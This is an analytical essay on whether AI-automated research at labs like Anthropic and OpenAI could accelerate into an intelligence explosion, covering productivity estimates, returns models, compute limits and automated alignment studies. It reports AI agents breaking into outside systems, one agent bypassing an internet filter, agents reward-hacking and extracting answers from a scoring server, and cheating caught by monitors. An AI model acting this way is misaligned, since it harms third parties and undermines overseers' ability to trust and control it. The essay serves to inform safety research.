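The employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for an older model a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't translate directly into equal gains for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff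 survey for its sample size, questions and framing.

The human-share formula shows how both figures could be right, with an employee getting a twelvefold gain on some tasks while the company only doubles its pace. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at the work it helps with and has no effect on the rest. The whole process would go twice as fast if the unaffected part had originally taken about 45% of the time, because 0.45 + 0.55/12 is about 0.5. The 45% is an illustration rather than an estimate of Anthropic's human share, because the calculation takes the poll at face value and leaves out computing power and other inputs that affect the pace of model improvement.

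Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Those reasons may be good, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

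### Has learning time shrunk?

Much of what Engelbart's staff had to learn was how to use the tool itself, such as the chords on the keyset and the codes that changed the view. People who direct AI agents also need time to understand what the agents have produced and to choose their next tasks. The evidence suggests that only the time spent learning the tool has shrunk.

The evidence that tools now take less time to learn is indirect. A researcher can describe a task to an agent in ordinary English and ask it how an unfamiliar system works. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Agents seem to be giving researchers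 help that once had to come from colleagues. If tools now take less time to learn, frequently replacing them takes up less of a team's time than it did at ARC.

However, OpenAI's evidence is mostly about troubleshooting, and it doesn't measure how long people take to become good at directing agents. The developers in METR's trial had no trouble starting to use AI, but they could not tell whether it was helping them. People may now spend some of what used to be training time using a tool badly without knowing it.

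Understanding the results seems to have become a larger part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint at Anthropic, which called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Automatic tests do not remove this constraint. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) reports that an agent attempting a few of the tasks from the developer trial often wrote code that passed all the tests, but its code very rarely passed manual review. Engelbart chose programming partly because anyone can run a program and see if it works, but reviewers needed to know more than that for these tasks. Newer models probably do better, but they also produce much more code to review.

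Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated how far agents' output could exceed what people can read. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one, they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about a hundred million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. This comparison overstates the problem, because nobody needs to read every intermediate step, just as the head of a laboratory doesn't read every page of the staff's notebooks. But someone has to decide which steps matter, and if agents decide, people have to trust their selection.

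Anthropic's monitoring for dangerous behaviour already selects which cases people review. In August, the company had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform. Its system for reviewing their activity afterwards flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. This keeps the human workload small but doesn't help anyone understand a transcript faster. Lermen also warned that people tend to stop double-checking once the first few results prove correct. A company that measured only its speed could not tell whether its researchers were checking less because the work had improved or because they had grown careless.

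Choosing what to do next has changed least. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Similarly, McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

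Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has recently done well, where great persistence uncovers many easy gains. On that view, thousands of agents could make up for mediocre judgement by testing far more ideas than people would. But checking a mathematical argument often takes few resources, whereas testing a new way to train a model can take a lot of computing power.

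## Would compute, organisations or customers slow an AI-driven loop?

Even if agents did nearly all of the research and human time no longer limited the pace, the loop could still slow down. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments use compute that someone has to pay for. Engelbart's lab, ARC, relied heavily on one sponsor and closed soon after the funding stopped.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

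Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. If progress kept accelerating under those conditions, that would be a software intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. They count an improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same system would.

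To double the software once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But when the software itself does the research, each doubling also doubles the amount of work done per day. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the time a doubling takes, relative to the previous one:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up. At r = 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, so they slow down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

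| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First five doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 100 days | 300 days |
| 0.8 | 36 days | 61 days | 222 days |
| 1.0 | 30 days | 30 days | 152 days |
| 1.2 | 27 days | 19 days | 122 days |
| 3.0 | 19 days | 5 days | 74 days |

The threshold is 1, as it was for the feedback factor k. However, progress with r below 1 never stops, because the AI systems keep working, whereas the gains from a single boost approach a limit when k is below 1. Even at r = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson thought AI progress might already be about that fast when they wrote, counting growth in hardware. When r is above 1, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is about nine months at r = 1.2. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as the software approached physical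 limits.

The best evidence on r comes from Epoch AI, which compared the growth of software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out some improvements, such as better ways of using a model after training, and raised their best guess for AI to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more and more chips. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no human intervention.

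Their adjustments are matters of judgement, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up, models the process in more detail but relies heavily on the same estimates, so it is not independent support.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to combining efficiency and capability into one number. If enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. He defines efficiency as how much research a given amount of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, and capability as the share of research tasks AI can do. A company that improves only efficiency gets more copies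 of a system that still can't do the remaining tasks. If it improves only capability, it has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the tasks, but the ceiling this imposes rises as their share shrinks. The model assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another. With the value he uses for this substitution, halving the human share raises the ceiling almost sixfold. Under Amdahl's law, which allows no such substitution, the ceiling would only double.

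Tadepalli estimates one return for capability progress and another for efficiency progress, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. His estimate for capability is 3.45. His estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations that used the slowest fifth of those rates and in 85% of those that used the fastest fifth. The simulations also leave out any shortage of compute for experiments or for training new models, so 49% is probably too high if either shortage matters.

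Training time could slow the loop too. The formula for r assumes that a better system can start work as soon as its designers know how to build it, but training a leading model can take months. If every model took two months to train, there could be at most six generations a year, however good the researchers were. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will take less than 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 months in total. On this reasoning, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided that enough of the efficiency gain is left to improve the models.

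### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to a software explosion. The objection is easiest to see in a formula that economists use for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the research labour, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight:

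research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero and output cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32, which is close to the Forethought note's figure of about 30 for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. At ρ = −1 the ceiling is only 2. If ρ is zero or above, there is no ceiling. A ceiling of 32 would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a dramatic speed-up, so a compute bottleneck may exist but take effect too late to matter much.

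In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute and labour replace each other. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if the two inputs replace each other easily and below 1 if a shortage of one holds back the other.

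Two models gave opposite results on whether researchers can substitute for compute. The model that counted raw compute gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so more researchers could make up for scarce chips. The model that counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

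Both models start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Judged by the price of raw compute, which was falling, companies were using compute to replace other things. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale was getting more expensive, and judged by that price, companies probably couldn't do without the compute.

The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research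 and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the definitions may differ. Whitfill and Wu are among the nine economists who wrote this later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

Much of the dispute is about whether researchers have to run experiments close to the size of the largest models. If someone halves the compute needed to train a model, a company can run twice as many experiments of the old size on the same chips. But if it uses the saving to train a more powerful model, and only experiments at that new scale are informative, it can run no more of them than before. Eth and Davidson expect researchers to learn much of what they need from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute.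 Careful researchers could also design better tests, stop bad ones early and turn to methods that need little compute.

However, some evidence suggests that limited compute could slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe research by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and 1.5-fold at small ones. If many new algorithms help only bigger models, progress could fade once compute stops growing. But researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year, and with a fixed supply they might look for different algorithms.

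In a simpler model, compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third. Doubling labour alone then raises total input by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 26%, and r falls to a third of its value, which would take the image-recognition estimate from 1.4 to about 0.5. An automatic summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports a similar threefold cut, which puts the returns below 1. The two-thirds figure describes how laboratories have worked so far, and nobody has observed research labour growing a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed. But a fixed supply of chips would probably slow the loop considerably, and would stop the acceleration altogether unless AI researchers learned to get much more from each experiment.

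### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model it does if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year
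- the increase in research effort that comes from one more point of AI capability, for which they had almost no direct evidence
- the increase in capability that comes from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for many benchmarks, each time efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

The unknown number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

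To see how close the loop had come, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers no measurable help when Sonnet came out, and took the later figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well short of 15%. They thought even this was too high, because staff probably overestimated the effect and labour is only one input to research.

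The result is very sensitive to the survey answer. To reach 15% a point, the 16 points must have made research about nine times as productive. The twelvefold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls, taken literally, would exceed that. A twofold gain, at the top of METR's own survey estimates of the value of people's work, gives only about 4% a point, so choosing among self-reports can't settle the matter. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from little help to a great deal of help, so the latest models may have added more per point than the earlier ones.

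In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough is less useful than its guidance on what companies should measure, above all how much a better model adds to research.

The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents have so far found mostly the improvements that are easiest to reach. Some of those improvements have low ceilings. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Amdahl's law sets another limit, since eliminating the time spent on one step still leaves the time spent on the others. Cunningham and Shetty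 expect such limits to produce growth spurts, which would look like the start of an explosion until the easy improvements ran out.

Anthropic has applied a simpler test to its own progress. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, it found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR's assessment the following month is consistent with this. METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI, and that part alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Both judgements are uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below two.

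A twofold test is useful as a warning, since a company moving at twice its old speed has half as long to check each new model. But it measures speed, which is a poor guide to whether a loop will keep accelerating. According to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a system can begin to amplify its own improvements before anyone sees it accelerate, and it can also progress rapidly without amplifying them. As with k, different values of r are hard to tell apart in the early rounds. The first two doublings take about 58 days at r = 1.2 and 67 days at r = 0.8.

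### Who pays for the next round?

An AI laboratory can be the first user of its own tools, as Engelbart's was, and benefit from them without persuading outsiders to adopt them. But this use is expensive. In the OpenAI chart that Willison discussed, the median researcher's use reaches about $600 a day, or roughly $150,000 over 250 working days. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chips running those agents can't also run experiments or serve paying customers, so a laboratory that wants to expand all three has to raise more money.

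Customers have been slower to benefit than the laboratories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how programmers' use of AI affects software output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. An AI laboratory may lose less of the gain, because much of its code runs experiments and never has to attract users, but it still has to review the code and decide what to do with the results.

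Surveys of companies show a similar gap. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

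The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect organisations and customers to slow an AI-driven loop. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the economic effects of AI depend on how fast it spreads, and that people and institutions limit that speed because they have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because the gains depended on new layouts and ways of organising work. Engelbart made much the same point about his imaginary writing machine, and his difficulty interesting the ARPANET's users in NLS is consistent with it.

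The usual reply is that a loop inside a laboratory need not wait for other organisations to adopt AI, because an agent that improves a training method helps the laboratory on the same day, even if no hospital or law firm uses it. This seems right for software, as long as the laboratory can keep improving it with the chips it has. The argument is much less convincing for compute, because the laboratory has to pay for new chips with money from customers or investors.

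So far, slow adoption across the economy has not left the laboratories short of money. Cunningham and colleagues report that the revenue of leading AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, with Anthropic growing much faster. Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). A laboratory can evidently grow very quickly by selling to early adopters, many of them programmers, while most firms see little benefit. Early adopters' spending has been enough to fund the loop, which supports the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

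But revenue does not pay for most of the spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors finance much of it because they expect later profits. If most customers never get much value from AI, investors should eventually notice, and slow adoption would then make it more expensive for the laboratories to raise money. The growth figures therefore show that slow adoption has not slowed the loop yet, but they don't rule out that it could.

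A loop could also improve AI in ways that customers do not want to buy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable to the rest of the economy. Agents can practise most easily on tasks whose results are simple to check, such as making a program run faster. If they became superb at those tasks but only slightly better at everything else, a laboratory's algorithms could improve at an accelerating pace while its sales did not. The laboratory would then have to continue with roughly the chips it already had, and the compute dispute matters most in that case.

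Money does not always buy chips and places to run them, either. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an *Economist* report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects worth $85 billion had fallen through over three years. Developers can often build elsewhere, so these cancellations probably delayed growth in compute more than they reduced it. However, a year's delay matters far more to a loop whose rounds take a few weeks than to an ordinary business.

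### Brakes the laboratories applied themselves

In the summer of 2026, the laboratories also slowed parts of the loop on purpose. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reported that the company had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

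OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around a filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and in any use of them with tools. An agent can't run experiments without tools, so OpenAI was also halting its best automated researchers. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the length of the pause depended on its own judgement.

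Engelbart's work offers no precedent for pausing development because a system had broken into someone else's computer. The August pauses show that companies will sometimes give up speed when their systems behave dangerously, even when they have strong competitors. They are weaker evidence that companies would pause for long, since these pauses lasted only weeks, or that they would pause before an incident. Companies also can't respond to incidents they don't detect.

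A single two-week pause would make little difference to a loop that takes a month to double its software, since it would delay progress by only half a doubling. Repeated pauses could have a much larger effect. If every doubling required two weeks of safety work that could not be shortened, no doubling could take less than two weeks, even at r = 3. Progress could still reach 26 doublings a year, but it could not accelerate beyond that. Any other step that takes a fixed amount of time in every round, including human review, would also limit the speed of the loop unless the company skipped the step or handed it to the AI systems.

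## What happened when AI systems were set to do alignment research?

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did alignment research with little human help. Both used tasks whose results a test could score without human judgement. Engelbart had started with programming for much the same reason. The agents did well on these tasks, but in a bootstrapping loop their results must also improve the next automated researcher.

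### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The first study, from April, was about weak-to-strong supervision. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a substitute test, in which a small model stands in for the people and a larger one for the more capable system. The small model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and the larger model learns from the labels. If it learns to reproduce them exactly, it learns the mistakes too. Researchers hope the larger model has already learned enough about the task to infer what the labels were meant to capture and avoid some of the errors.

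The usual measure of success, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, uses three scores. One is the weak teacher's own score. Another is the score of the strong model after learning from the teacher with the method under test. The ceiling is the score that the strong model reaches if it learns from correct labels instead. Then

performance gap recovered = (method − weak)/(ceiling − weak).

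If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the method gets the strong model to 76, then the method has recovered 16 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a score of 0.8. A method scores 0 if the strong model only matches its teacher, and below 0 if it does worse.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues described giving this problem to nine agents powered by Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. Each agent came up with ideas and ran experiments in its own isolated workspace, and shared its findings and code with the others. A remote server kept the correct labels and returned a score for each submission.

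Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 cumulative hours of work that cost about $18,000.

Some of their methods were unusual, including one that scored 0.75 after discarding half of the training examples. It mostly kept examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, with similarity measured in the strong model's internal representation. If the teacher's label for one pair of replies conflicts with its labels for several nearly identical pairs, the odd label is probably a mistake. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

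The two authors spent a week on the problem and only tuned existing methods. Their 0.23 is therefore better evidence of how good those methods were than of what two researchers could have invented with the agents' time and computing power.

### How far the April result carried over

The 0.97 score is probably too high. The agents could submit any number of times, so they were choosing among their methods using the same data that produced the final score. Some also engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, selected lucky runs and, in some cases, extracted information about the correct answers from the scoring system. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

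As a better test of the methods, Wen and colleagues applied two of the best to other data, on tasks where the model had to judge whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code was correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The first method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the best human-tuned result. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on code. It depended heavily on what the strong model could do before training, and this model was poor at judging code.

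Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The model improved by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting Claude's initial preferences was too crude. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so they may never have tested the best method at that scale. A single failed trial is weak evidence against the agents' methods in general, but the study has no example of a method that helped a production model.

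The agents also improved faster and reached higher final scores when humans gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion, such as changing how much weight each example gets. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score. In earlier development runs, however, agents did worse with more detailed guidance that required them to follow a fixed sequence of steps or choose from a list of specific ideas.

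### Fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour

In the second study, from August, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could fix models that misbehave. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads). For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research compiled by other agents, propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring. The agent was not allowed to train the model to copy a stronger model's behaviour.

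Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They used a geometric mean to combine the three to five benchmarks for each failure. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark scores zero overall, so agents could not score well by fixing only the easy cases. The best methods scored between 26%, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking.

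Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, because high scores on familiar benchmarks might only mean that the agents had learned those benchmarks' quirks. The hidden test for prompt injection moved to a setting where the model uses tools. The hidden test for power seeking was easier, because it used other games from a collection the agents were already working on. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Training against several benchmarks seems to have been essential, since methods optimised on just one did not generalise.

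A further test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and an AI judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The agents' methods improved the results for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but in separate week-long runs agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

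The effect of the repairs on general capability is less clear. In the first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that the methods preserved it. In the later version they added "largely" and limited the title's claim to well-characterised failures. The appendices explain this caution, reporting that the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error and so passed the capability check, but the check used so few test questions that it could only catch drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be chance, so the methods probably achieved some of the safety gain by making the models less useful.

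### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, however, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat.

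Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing how it did. The agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure. The results on deception show how much this difference may matter. According to Anthropic's summary of the August study, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. But the best agent method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Both had the same core approach of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. They differed mostly in their refinements, and the researchers had no chance to refine their ideas.

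Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good, with a true score of 50, and measurement error typically moved each score by 5 points. The highest score would be about 63. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They tested each human idea with three training runs, but there were far fewer human ideas to pick from.

The costs may be more informative than the scores. Each agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150. Not counting the computing power for training, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. A company can get a hundred or more tested proposals for about the price of one untested proposal. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then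 refine the methods the agents find.

Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. They infer that agents may no longer need guidance from experienced researchers. But every run began with the survey of human research. When they removed the survey from one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. Of all the methods proposed for sycophancy, 98% used one published technique. The agents evidently did not need a new human idea, but they still relied on years of earlier human research. The survey may also explain why human directions helped in April but made no difference in August.

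### Work outside Anthropic

No outside group appears to have replicated either study, although Anthropic released the code for both. OpenAI says its goal is for the automated researcher it is building to advance alignment as well as deep learning.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the closest work from another company, studies a different part of the job, which is how well an agent designs tests. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to replace having ideas as the bottleneck in alignment research. Li and several of the others work at Meta, and the team asked an agent powered by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build a benchmark of ten tasks for AI research agents and revise it over ten rounds.

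Without direction, the agent built a benchmark that was too easy to distinguish good research agents from better ones, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. The researchers then directed the agent to build two benchmarks of their choosing. The first tested whether an AI system can tell if a reviewer's criticism of a paper has really been answered. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version the agent built from a one-sentence instruction and 66 on the version it built from a detailed specification and selected source material. The second tested whether a system avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed, and Opus 5 scored 91 and 84 on the corresponding versions.

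A benchmark can also be hard because it is broken. Li and colleagues used AI judges to check for this, but the judges were also Muse Spark. The unaided result comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject, so the comparison is rough. Still, detailed human direction helped here but made no difference in Chen and colleagues' study, probably because their agents already had a score to improve, whereas Meta's agent had to decide what was worth scoring.

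### Did either study close the loop?

ARC completed the bootstrapping loop when its programmers used one version of NLS to write the next. AI-assisted alignment would do the same if an automated researcher's results were used to build its successor, and the successor proved better at alignment research or more trustworthy.

The April study does not meet this test. It produced methods for training a small model to predict people's preferences, and the one attempt to use such a method on a Claude model had no measurable effect. Neither paper reports that Anthropic used the April methods to train Opus 4.8, the model behind the August agents.

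People carried lessons from the April study to the August one, and Wen and Kirchner worked on both. In August, agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark, and AI monitors read their code before each run and their transcripts afterwards. Anthropic says it added the transcript monitoring because it had learned how Claude cheats. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and the paper reports no methods from those 39. The changes resemble Engelbart's bootstrapping because a team learned from using its tool and built a better one. Wen and colleagues gave no cheating rate for April, so it is unknown whether agents cheated less as a result.

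Each run also contained a small feedback loop, in which agents read one another's results and built on them. When the researchers removed the shared forum in a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. But the model did not change during a run, and what the agents learned helped with the one failure they were working on.

One experiment in the August study came much closer. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 could change the model only by creating training data, and had to reduce all ten failures without making any of them significantly worse. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a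 perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is roughly one step of the scheme that Bowkis and colleagues sketched, in which each agent helps to align a more capable one. The result is impressive, but the two percentages are not quite comparable. Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on Petri audits, and the 65% comes from those same audits, while Anthropic's full training had to achieve many things that they don't measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the repairs would survive further reinforcement learning, which a model would normally go through before anyone used it as a researcher.

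Above all, they do not report putting the repaired model to work on alignment research, so we can't tell whether the repair made it a better or more honest researcher. The experiment would not be hard to set up. Anthropic could give the repaired and unrepaired versions the same research task and compare their methods and how often they cheat. If the unrepaired version cheated in 2.4% of attempts and the repair halved that, each version would need about 1,900 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In total, that is a little over twice the size of the August study. The experiment would miss any cheating that the monitors missed, but it would be the first direct measurement of whether one round had made the next more trustworthy.

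In the studies so far, AI systems have sped up single tasks. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect an alignment loop to run more slowly than a capability loop. With 30-minute training runs, an agent can test at most 96 methods in 48 hours. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and if each test took two days, the agent could test only one method in the same 48 hours.

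### Could the loop extend to problems that nobody can score?

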